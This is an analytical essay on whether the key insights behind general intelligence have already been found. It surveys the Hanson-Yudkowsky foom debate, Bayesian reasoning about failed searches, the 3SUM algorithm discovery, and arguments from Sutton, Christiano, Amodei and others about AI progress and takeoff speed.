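# Have the big, simple insights about intelligence already been found?

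## What the question is and where it came from

Economists, AI researchers and hobbyists have argued since at least 2008, mostly on blogs and forums, about whether general intelligence rests on a few big, simple insights and, if so, whether people have already found them. The answer would help forecast whether AI will improve steadily or in jumps, and how much warning people would get before a jump.

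A short version of the argument appears in the comments on *Why AI may not foom*, a post that was on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, by May 2013. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast.) A commenter argued against the existence of "important, chunky undiscovered insights" into intelligence. The commenter reasoned that such insights would probably be simple and that someone would probably have discovered simple ones already, so the fact that nobody has is evidence that they don't exist. The commenter also said that engineering undergraduates now learn things the mathematicians Euler and Gauss discovered centuries ago, while the discoveries of Grothendieck, a twentieth-century genius, are used far less broadly.

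Another commenter objected that an "undiscovered insight" is by definition one nobody has discovered, so it makes no sense to rule such insights out because people would have discovered them. This commenter thought that big insights exist, but that "we seem to have discovered a lot of them already". The reply was that the two did not seem to disagree on anything. The exchange ended with a proposal to plot the number of big insights per year to see whether it was falling, and a worry that nobody can tell yet whether a recent insight will turn out to be big.

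The complaint about wording is easy to answer, because the argument works as a claim about probability. A long search that finds nothing makes it less likely that there is something to find. The rest of the reply is more serious. If the search has turned up many big insights, then intelligence is a subject that has them, and whether more remain depends on how many there were to begin with. So both commenters expect that few big insights are left, but for different reasons.

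### The debate behind the exchange

The post took its premise, that few deep and chunky insights remain, from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued in a long series of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI later collected the posts, a transcript and some later writing in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the dispute was about whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else by finding a few key ideas. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would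 convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. A 50% improvement to something that accounts for 5% of performance raises performance by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. An insight into intelligence would improve the thinking that produces everything else, and he thought programmers with such insights might gain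 a discontinuous advantage over those without them. Hanson later narrowed the disagreement to one point: "our key dispute is about the lumpiness and number of key insights" (quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page mapping the dispute). In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he still thought a sudden local foom unlikely, because innovation is rarely that lumpy.

### Insight, big, simple, lumpy

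In this report, an insight is a transferable idea that improves what a system can do without using more resources. Buying more computers does not count, and neither does a tweak that helps a single program. Yudkowsky defined the term similarly in the debate, as a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Hanson accepted this definition but pointed out that insights differ enormously in how wide a range of problems they cover. He guessed that their scope roughly follows a power law, with a great many narrow insights and a few extremely broad ones.

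A big insight is one that changes how most of a field works or brings a large gain across many tasks. A simple insight is one that can be stated briefly once it is known, even if it was hard to find. A simple core of intelligence is a stronger idea. It would be a short algorithm or principle that accounts for most of general intelligence. If ten big, simple insights each accounted for a tenth of intelligence, there would be no such core.

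Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. *Lumpiness*, a page on the same wiki, traces this usage to Hanson. Hanson's power law does not settle how lumpy AI is. If large insights are rare enough, the small ones together account for most of the value, but if large insights are somewhat less rare, the largest few outweigh all the rest.

The commenter infers that an insight with a large effect will have a short description, and that an insight with a short description will be easy to discover, but neither inference necessarily holds.

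Hanson estimates that the growth rate of the human economy rose roughly a hundredfold when farming arrived. In his account, people slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live off one place instead of wandering, and no simple idea lay behind the change.

Another commenter under *Why AI may not foom* used map colouring to show that a short idea need not be easy. The proof that five colours are enough to colour any map, with no two neighbouring countries alike, fills half a page. The claim that four colours are enough is just as short to state, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. The example is about proving a statement, not thinking of it, so it fits AI only loosely. The nearest equivalent would be a method that takes one line to write down but decades to get running.

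### What depends on the answer

The original post contains a small model that makes the stakes for speed fairly concrete. Let $u$ be the quality of an AI's software, $h$ the hardware it has, and $r$ the ease of finding further improvements. The AI's intelligence is $u \times h$, and its software improves at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = r\,h\,u,$$

which is ordinary exponential growth, like money in a bank account. Everything then hangs on the interest rate. To estimate it, the post supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do) arrives in 2080, as capable as all the world's AI researchers together, after 80 years of research counted from 2000. Such a system adds one research-year of progress per year to a stock of 80. That is growth of 1.25% a year, and a doubling time of $80 \ln 2$, or about 55 years (the post gives 58).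 A commenter objected that the choice of 2000 as year zero is arbitrary and drives the result. It does: with AGI in 2030 and the same starting year, the doubling time falls to 21 years. But no plausible choice of dates brings it down to a weekend.

A missing insight could make progress jump. The post describes a hypothetical list of all possible software improvements, ranked by gain per unit of effort and divided into tiers that each double the quality of the software. If every tier takes twice as much work as the one before, an AI that has just doubled in ability gets through the next tier in the same time as the last, and growth stays smooth. But a single idea that multiplies performance by sixteen would cover four tiers at once. Progress would then jump unless finding the idea took as much work as four ordinary tiers. The 55-year figure therefore depends on the assumption that no such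 idea is within reach.

Lumpiness is not the only thing that governs speed, though, and the debate often ran it together with another variable. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement an AI gets back from each improvement it reinvests in itself. He called the return $k$, after the number that tells nuclear engineers whether a chain reaction grows or dies out, and he sketched three scenarios:

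- With $k$ below one, there is a "fizzle", and better AIs accomplish little more than their predecessors did.
- With $k$ slightly above one, there is "combustion", in which economic growth speeds up over a period that leaves people some chance to react.
- With $k$ well above one and reinvestment fast, there is an "explosion".

An intelligence explosion could come entirely from small improvements if each one led to the next quickly enough, but if returns were low, even a big insight would produce only one jump and then a plateau.

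A jump also doesn't have to favour one team. In the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks. With simple insights, these effects work against each other, because an idea that fits in a sentence is also easy to pass on. Hardware can also make progress more gradual. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that people might learn all the important facts about intelligence early but lack the computing power to run the result cheaply, in which case AI would advance only as fast as chips improved.

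The number of missing insights also affects how well anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. The commenter who brought up map colouring compared forecasting the growth of intelligence to forecasting how quickly people would solve Hilbert's problems, a list of unsolved mathematical problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900. Mathematicians solved some at once and others are still open, and nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has solved it. The commenter concluded that such forecasts are silly.

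That goes too far, because delays average out when there are many of them. Suppose insights arrive one after another, at random, at a constant average rate. If AGI needs $n$ more of them, the uncertainty in the total wait (its standard deviation) is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the expected wait. With a hundred small insights to go, that is 10%, so extending the trend line should work reasonably well. With one insight to go, it is 100%. A forecast of twenty years is then compatible with AGI arriving next year or in fifty years, and past progress on benchmarks does little to narrow the range.

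### Four positions

People who have thought about the question hold one of four views, or some mixture of them.

A simple, powerful insight into intelligence would have been found by now, and the failure to find one suggests that none exists. A commenter in a January 2014 thread, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, reached the same conclusion from fifty years of AI research.

*It has been found.* The big insights exist and people already have them, so that what remains is refinement, engineering and more computing power.

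*It is still missing.* At least one decisive idea remains undiscovered, and AGI waits on it.

One answer is that there are no big, simple insights about intelligence to find, because it is a large collection of parts with no short principle behind them. Robin Hanson suggests this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he likens intelligence to organisms and industry, which progress through lots of little things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson implied something similar in 2012 when he doubted that AI has a single "key".

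These views overlap. People who say a simple insight would have been found by now and people who say none exists both expect no big insights ahead, but they rely on different evidence. If the search so far has been limited, the first group's argument fails, but Hanson's comparison with organisms and industry can still stand. People who think the big insights have already been found disagree with Hanson about AI's past but make much the same prediction about its future.

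Only the view that something is still missing predicts a jump, and even then the discovery may not be made by a person. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that if human intelligence has a secret ingredient, evolution found it by blind search. Training a neural network is also a search, which adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Training might find the same ingredient without anyone ever stating it, and a plot of human insights per year would not show the discovery.

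## The case that a simple insight would have been found by now

The LessWrong commenter fitted a four-step argument into two sentences:

1. A simple insight that greatly improved AI would be very valuable, so people would look for it.
2. Many able people have looked for decades.
3. People find simple ideas before complicated ones.
4. Nobody has found this one.

So a simple insight probably doesn't exist. Anyone who thinks deep learning is that insight will reject the fourth premise, but can still use the other three to argue against another insight as big.

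### Secrets in a crowded field

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the first two premises in a series of online discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021. He began by observing that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that bigger returns attract more people to do it. If a small idea with a large effect is still undiscovered, everyone who stood to gain from it must have missed it, which is less likely the more people have searched the area. Christiano allowed for exceptions such as the Wright brothers, who knew a few things about flight that others didn't. Few people were trying to build an aeroplane then, because the first ones were worth very little.

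Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and more surprised with each year that the field grew. He accepted that the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, was evidence against his view. It came from a small team in 2017. He looked up the original results during the conversation and read them as showing roughly a hundredfold saving in training compute on English-to-German translation and a tenfold saving on English-to-French. He still thought that most of the record supported his view, and that later gains would be smaller as each area became more crowded.

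However, it is hard to tell which areas are crowded. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. AI as a whole is crowded now, but nobody can tell whether the part containing a missing insight is crowded without knowing what the insight is. After a surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can always define the area narrowly enough that few people seem to have been working on it. His rule is therefore most useful for tasks that many teams already compete on, such as machine translation.

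Yudkowsky objected that employers mostly pay researchers to work where the payoff is predictable. He thought many more ideas on the level of the transformer remained to be found, and he doubted that core research gains much from teams of more than about fifty people.

Simple ideas are also so easy to pass on that the finder may capture only a small part of their value to the world, which weakens the incentive to look for them. Academic credit makes up for some of this, since it goes to whoever publishes first.

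### How fast programmers run out of improvements

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and deep learning, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that people use up the good ideas quickly. He describes progress in terms of the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A young field starts far from this frontier, so engineers can find improvements without downsides, but in a mature field they have to make trade-offs.

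Cannell's main example is video games. Every few years, new hardware arrived with several times the speed and memory of the last generation. This made new algorithms practical and partly changed the limits of what games could do. Programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote much of *Doom* and *Quake*, reached the new limits fairly quickly, not over decades. Cannell adds that programmers long ago got everything they could out of the old Atari consoles, and that an engineer is unlikely ever to get a modern game engine running on one.

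Cannell thinks the same has happened with intelligence. Evolution tested brain designs over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar ones in distant lineages, and AI researchers then rediscovered those designs as neural networks. A drastically better design would have to lie in a rare, isolated region of the design space. It would also have to beat current methods by many orders of magnitude on chips that manufacturers increasingly tailor to those methods. He counts every year of smooth progress as further evidence that no such design exists.

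The Atari example shows that old hardware has a limit, but not how soon programmers reached it. Game programmers also had unusually good feedback, because they knew what they wanted and could see within minutes whether a game ran faster, whereas a serious test of a new way to train AI can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Evolution's search was also restricted. Every intermediate animal had to survive and reproduce, so evolution could not cross a wide stretch of bad designs to reach a good one. Its failure to find an isolated design is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Chips specialised for current methods also make a rival idea look worse in its first tests than it would on hardware built for it.

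Cannell's history of games also suggests that the search for simple insights has been shorter than the argument assumes. If new hardware makes new algorithms worthwhile, then the effective search for ideas that need today's scale began only when the hardware arrived, and decades of earlier work on slow machines are weak evidence that no such ideas remain. A researcher in 1985 could have had such an idea, tried it and seen no benefit.

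### How much a failed search proves

Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone searches, that the insight exists. Let $d$ be the detection probability, the chance that people would have found and recognised it by now if it existed. If there is no insight, the search is certain to fail. If there is one, the search fails with probability $1-d$. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the insight exists after the search has failed:

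$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}.$$

The table applies the formula to three starting probabilities.

| Detection probability $d$ | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 44% | 88% |

A failed search lowers the probability that a simple insight exists, unless $d$, the chance that the search would have found such an insight if it existed, is zero. If the probability was 50% before the search, it falls to about 44% when $d$ is 0.2 and to about 9% when $d$ is 0.9.

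Two people who agree on $d$ can still end up far apart if their starting estimates differ. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed starting estimates with Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, in the same 2021 conversations. Bensinger argued that the history of other industries is a poor guide to what an AI algorithm could do, because even prices in a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts that nobody has discovered yet. Shah thought that history was a reasonable place to start. For example, most people would bet heavily against a stranger called Alice having a fake skeleton hidden in her house if all they knew was that few houses contain one, but they would change their minds on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah started at about a 5% chance of a sudden break in AI progress and had seen nothing about AI that would move him far from it.

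Anyone who starts from a low number should check whether it already reflects AI researchers' failure to find a big insight. If it does, putting it into the formula counts that failure twice.

Philosophers have studied this kind of inference because of the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", which US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used when nobody could find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, tested the slogan with the Law of Likelihood. Under this rule, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a missing insight the ratio is $1-d$ to 1, so not finding the insight is some evidence that it doesn't exist, and the slogan is false if taken literally. Sober thinks its users should mean that absence of evidence is typically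 not *much* evidence of absence.

His main example is the fossil record. A fossil midway between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that they don't, because few animals leave fossils and people dig up few of those. Sober also discusses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. If the holes in a net let small fish escape, a catch of large fish is no evidence about whether the lake has small ones. Limited compute has a similar effect in AI, because researchers' experiments will miss any idea that works only in training runs larger than they can pay for.

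The inference is sound when the thing would very probably have left a trace and someone would very probably have noticed it. Another philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, adds the condition that the news would have reached the person drawing the conclusion. An insight into intelligence could fail any one of these conditions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone tried the idea, a 70% chance that it visibly worked when they did, and an 80% chance that other people then saw its importance. Together, these fairly high figures make $d$ only 0.45, and a starting chance of 50% falls only to 36%.

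The second premise, that many people have looked, is weaker if they all looked in the same places. If a thousand researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of finding the insight, $d$ is over 99%. If they instead belong to ten schools of thought whose members all succeed or fail together, $d$ is about 5%. The true figure for AI is somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the number of people in the field.

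A failed search also makes it more likely that any remaining insight is hard to find. Suppose again that the insight has an even chance of existing and that, if it exists, it is equally likely to be easy ($d = 0.9$) or hard ($d = 0.2$) to find. After one failed search, the chance that it exists is 31%, and if it does exist, the chance that it is hard to find is nearly nine in ten. A second equally thorough search that fails lowers the chance that it exists only to about 25%. Cannell is right that each year without a discovery is evidence, but this evidence tends to get weaker each year unless people start to search harder or in new places.

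### Why a short idea can be hard to find

The third premise, that people find simple ideas first, depends on what "simple" means. A 200-bit computer program is short, about the length of 25 typed characters, but there are $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, strings of that length. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than $10^{34}$ years to test them all, and if each candidate is a learning algorithm, each test requires training a system.

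That overstates the difficulty, because people combine concepts they already have. If the insight combines five known techniques out of a thousand, there are about eight trillion possibilities, which is vastly fewer than $10^{60}$ but still far more than anyone could try. The difficulty therefore depends on how short the idea is in terms of the concepts available to the searchers. An idea that takes one sentence to state today may have taken much longer to state before someone invented the words in it.

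Theoretical computer science recently produced a good test of the premise. The 3SUM problem takes one line to state: do any three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero? The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and decades of research had only shaved small factors off that. Experts took this lack of progress as evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can bring the exponent below 2. Researchers then relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard.

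*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered, which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The same method sped up five of the seven stubborn problems listed in the paper's introduction. Because of known links between those five problems, one new technique was enough to improve them all, so the decades of failure on them were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

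The first version built on matrix-multiplication techniques from 1981 and 1982, and its central part took about 18 pages to explain. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different solution for whole numbers in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. It takes about five pages. They write each number in binary and treat it as the set of positions where it has a 1. If two numbers have no such position in common, adding them is the same as merging their sets. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, and their sum, 7, is 111. The algorithm can therefore look for two non-overlapping sets that merge into a third, which a method based on simple subtraction can do efficiently. Most pairs of numbers do overlap, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random and repeats the search enough times that it will very probably find a solution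 if one exists.

Much of this already existed. The method for merging sets had appeared in a 2010 paper about a different kind of problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cited that paper but did not use the method in this way. The computer scientist Jesper Nederlof told Chan and colleagues that he had described some similar ideas for the remaining part in an unpublished note, which members of a 2022 workshop had received.

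Specialists can therefore go many years without finding a short solution made largely of known parts. One case can't show how often this happens, and the history of other late discoveries is a better guide. The practical gain was also tiny, since for a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps even if the new method has no extra overhead. No company had a reason to look for it. The case is strong evidence against the idea that experts soon find whatever is simple, but much weaker evidence against Christiano's claim about ideas worth a lot of money.

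### Searching with clues

The best defence of the third premise is that researchers can tell when they are getting closer to an answer. Imagine a lock with 200 switches. A thief may need $2^{200}$ tries if the lock gives no sign until every switch is right, but 200 are enough if each switch clicks when it is right. If the lock clicks only when a block of 20 switches is right, the thief may need about ten million tries, and with blocks of 40, about five trillion. The number of tries depends much more on the size of the largest block that has to be right all at once than on the length of the whole combination.

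Deep learning has produced many insights. Christiano pointed out in 2021 that several separate changes made very deep networks trainable. They included shortcuts that carry information past a layer and a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range. Most of these changes helped on their own, and they came from different places. Yudkowsky called the ability to train deep networks a big insight, but he agreed that it took time to develop and that few of the inventions behind it brought a huge jump immediately.

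Researchers can sometimes create clues where there were none. An aeroplane either flies or doesn't, but the Wright brothers' wind tunnel let them compare wings long before they had a machine that could carry anyone. Small training runs give AI researchers similar clues, as long as a method that works better at small scale also works better at large scale.

Researchers may get no clues about a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose advantage grows with compute, because it may look useless in a small test. Clues are also missing when several parts help only in combination, or when an attempt either succeeds or fails with no partial progress. The 3SUM problem seems to have been like this. Before Claude's discovery, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same kind of approach with other algebraic identities, "without success". The general plan was sound, but it needed an identity with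 the right structure, and they apparently had no sign of how close they were.

Yudkowsky thinks that being nearly right often earns nothing. His example is that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and did a tenth as much business. But this example is about customers, and a laboratory can measure an improvement too small for any customer to pay for. His point applies to the search for insights about intelligence only if a nearly complete idea also shows no benefit in the laboratory.

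When researchers find clues to an idea along the way, they tend to discover it in pieces, each with a modest gain, so even a very important idea may never cause a jump in progress. Ideas without such clues are more likely to arrive all at once, but a long search can also easily miss them. The argument that a simple insight would have been found by now is therefore weakest when applied to the insights that would make AI progress sudden.

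The strength of this argument may change soon, because the detection probability $d$ depends on who is searching. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm after people had failed for decades. Chan and colleagues report that two other researchers then used swarms of AI agents to help cut the explanation of its central part from 18 pages to seven. AI systems could also search for better AI methods. Suppose that, after the human search, someone believes there is a 33% chance that a simple insight remains undiscovered. If AI systems then carried out a search with a detection probability of 0.8 and also found nothing, that person should lower the estimate to 9%.

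## The case that the big insights are already known

The second commenter in the LessWrong exchange thought that people had already found plenty of simple insights about intelligence. The argument that a simple insight would have been found by now assumes that nobody has found one. Anyone who looks only at what is still undiscovered will miss all the insights that people have found.

A failed search for new insights into intelligence may show that few remain, but it can't show that there never were any, because people may have already found them. Chemists are in a similar position with the elements. Francium, which Marguerite Perey discovered in 1939, was the last element found in nature before being made artificially. If a chemist searches rocks for new elements today and finds none, that is good evidence that few or none are left, because earlier chemists found the others.

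This answers the logical point, but the case still depends on two factual claims: that the known ideas are big and simple, and that they are enough to build AGI.

### Eight candidates

**Universal computation.** In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. If thinking is a procedure that someone could spell out step by step, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can do it.

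**Bayesian inference** is the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, used earlier to work out what a failed search proves. Its formula fits on one line and works for any hypotheses that make definite predictions.

**Solomonoff induction.** Bayes' rule requires starting probabilities but doesn't provide them. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed taking every computer program that could have produced the data so far and giving a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Each program's prediction of what comes next then counts in proportion to its weight. This method can learn any pattern that a program can generate, but no computer can run it exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

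**Gradient descent with backpropagation.** Let $\theta$ stand for a network's internal numbers and $L(\theta)$ for its error. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces $\theta$ with

$$\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

which is a small step, of a size set by $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation finds that direction by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the network's output. It costs only about as much as a few ordinary runs of the network, even with billions of numbers to adjust. The pair works on almost anything whose error changes smoothly.

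**Learning from reward.** A system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward than it predicted. It needs no examples of correct behaviour, so it can train on any task that someone can score, from a board game to running a website.

**Evolutionary search** copies a design with random changes, keeps the copies that do best, and repeats. It needs only a way to compare designs. Natural selection produced the human brain this way, but slowly, because each trial yields only a single score, which doesn't show which change to make next.

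A network with **attention** takes each word in a text, scores how relevant every other word is to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the information those words carry. The transformer, which is built around attention, was designed for translation. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking put the gain in efficiency at about fiftyfold on one translation benchmark. Almost the same design now handles images, sound and video games.

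In **next-token prediction at scale**, a network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. Its error is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The objective is general because people write about almost everything. For example, working out who committed the crime helps a network predict the last page of a detective story.

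Gradient descent with backpropagation, evolutionary search and learning from reward are optimisation methods, which search for a system that scores well on some measure. They overlap, since most current systems that learn from reward use gradient descent. Next-token prediction is one such measure, and attention is part of a network's design. Bayesian inference and Solomonoff induction describe ideal learning, and universal computation concerns what machines can compute.

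Not all eight fully qualify as insights if an insight has to improve a system without using more resources. Scale uses more resources, so the only parts of the last one that count are the choice of objective and the discovery that it keeps improving results as compute grows. Neither Turing's theorem nor Solomonoff's recipe makes any particular program better. A strict count might therefore include only four or five, while a generous one could reach a dozen by separating gradient descent from backpropagation and adding a few more.

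### General methods and more compute

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known early statement of the view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

Researchers usually plan as though the amount of computation will stay fixed for the length of a project. If it does, about the only way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and eventually a more general method with much more computation does better. In chess, most researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used deep search on special hardware. Sutton describes a similar pattern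 in Go, where it came twenty years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton thought that two methods, search and learning, could keep scaling in this way without limit. He also argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because the world is, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. This is a good reply to Hanson's comparison of intelligence with organisms and industry, because a mind may well contain many little things, but the process that put them there could still be simple enough to describe on a page.

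Sutton did not claim that people already had the whole process. He wrote that large amounts of computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means took ideas. Convolution, which he credits with much of the success in vision, is based on the idea that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

Sutton himself seems unconvinced by today's systems. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection as being that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel. Patel wasn't sure that Sutton would put it this way.

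According to a reassessment of Sutton's essay published on the economics website Econlib in February 2026, scaling works but probably won't be enough on its own. Part of the argument rests on a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which an AI's knowledge is like points scattered over a landscape. Scaling adds points and narrows the average gap between them, but gaps remain, and users land in the wide ones more often than the average suggests. If one gap is a mile wide and another is nine, the average is five miles, but someone who lands at a random spot across the two will be in the wider one nine times out of ten.

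Econlib's other evidence is that GPT-4 needed not only scale but also better architectures than earlier systems had and training on people's ratings of its answers. A reader correctly replied that calling for better general learning algorithms doesn't refute Sutton. Training on ratings is also a form of learning from reward, so it supports the view that known insights are enough once engineers combine and refine them. Gans's gaps are a more serious problem for that view, but they come from a theoretical model, and we would need measurements to know how quickly they close in practice.

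AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, considers what would follow if intelligence rested on one simple algorithm. If people haven't found it yet, finding it might cause a jump in AI progress. If they have found it but don't yet have AGI, they probably only lack enough hardware to run it, and hardware usually improves smoothly. One reason the page gives for suspecting that such an algorithm exists is that deep learning may already be it.

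AI Impacts finds the argument for a jump weak. People have invented many simple things, yet single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and AI Impacts had verified only around five. This counts against a jump from an undiscovered algorithm, but not against the view that people already have the algorithm, because any jump from finding it would have already happened.

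AI Impacts also doubts that hardware alone would cause a jump. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would normally have bought it already. The exception is when the opportunity is new, for example because someone has just found a method that makes good use of far more hardware.

### Whether current methods are enough

The modern form of the view is that current methods will reach AGI with more compute, better data and steady refinement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute". He had listed seven things that mattered:

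- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two techniques for keeping the network's calculations numerically stable

He thought clever new methods mattered much less. He said learning from reward now scales the way next-token prediction did, with scores on many tasks rising by about the same amount each time training length doubles. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

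Three of the seven items (compute, quantity of data and length of training) are plainly resources. A scalable objective and numerical stability are ideas that someone had to find, so the hypothesis allows for several big insights. It implies only that people had found the necessary ones by about 2017.

Amodei's evidence includes the change he saw between OpenAI's first two GPT models. GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. When given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a rough version of linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem and nobody had programmed the method in.

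Amodei also admitted that he finds it puzzling that language models train on trillions of words when people manage with far fewer. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million, so a trillion is more than 4,000 times as many. He explains the gap by saying that a model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already built much into a newborn's brain. Training would then have to replace part of evolution as well as a child's learning. He guessed that the difference probably doesn't matter, since a trained model adapts well to new material within a single long text.

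Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a narrower claim to Patel in May 2025. He said that even if algorithms stopped improving, the current ones would be enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. His colleague Trenton Bricken thought automation would be worth paying for even if developers had to teach the models every task separately. The economic argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the models have everything needed for general intelligence, since a person can start an unfamiliar job without thousands of recordings of other people doing it.

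Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that automating the whole economy could require millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It answers that the plan is to have AI improve the software first, because today's algorithms need too much data. Forethought's forecast of fast progress therefore depends on better algorithms, which fits Douglas's view only if the improvements are refinements. If learning from as little data as people do requires a new principle, at least one big insight is still missing.

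Heads of other leading laboratories have talked as if few obstacles to AGI remain. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named compute as the biggest bottleneck in April 2026, and by October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) in the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". If AGI has already arrived, the known insights were enough. But Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that the company was using "AGI" as a marketing term. All these people run companies that benefit when investors believe such claims.

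In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, as Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. This suggests that most of them doubted the big insights were already known, but they answered well before Claude found its algorithm for 3SUM. The result is also about scaling, so someone who expected success from scaling plus a few years of ordinary refinement could have given the same answer.

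Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at much of the engineering behind large training runs. He doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he expects good ideas to become more valuable as execution gets easier. If he is right about the engineering, the next few years will be a good test of the claim that only engineering remains. That claim will be hard to defend if AI takes over most of the engineering and AGI still doesn't arrive.

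Most of the alternatives that researchers have tried brought little improvement, which also supports the case that the big insights are already known. Researchers have built networks that train other networks, given networks access to their own internal numbers, evolved new designs by simulation, and copied learning rules from biology. The ideas that did help usually fitted into existing systems without replacing them. But this is another argument from a failed search, so it is weak evidence against any method that needs more compute than those experiments had.

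One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online discussion, objects that a very strong mind needs a whole set of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a long, varied search with rich feedback. AI has succeeded at steadily more novel tasks, but the participant asks what justifies assuming that this will continue until AI can do any task. Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, saying that a fairly simple core of intelligence is still undiscovered.

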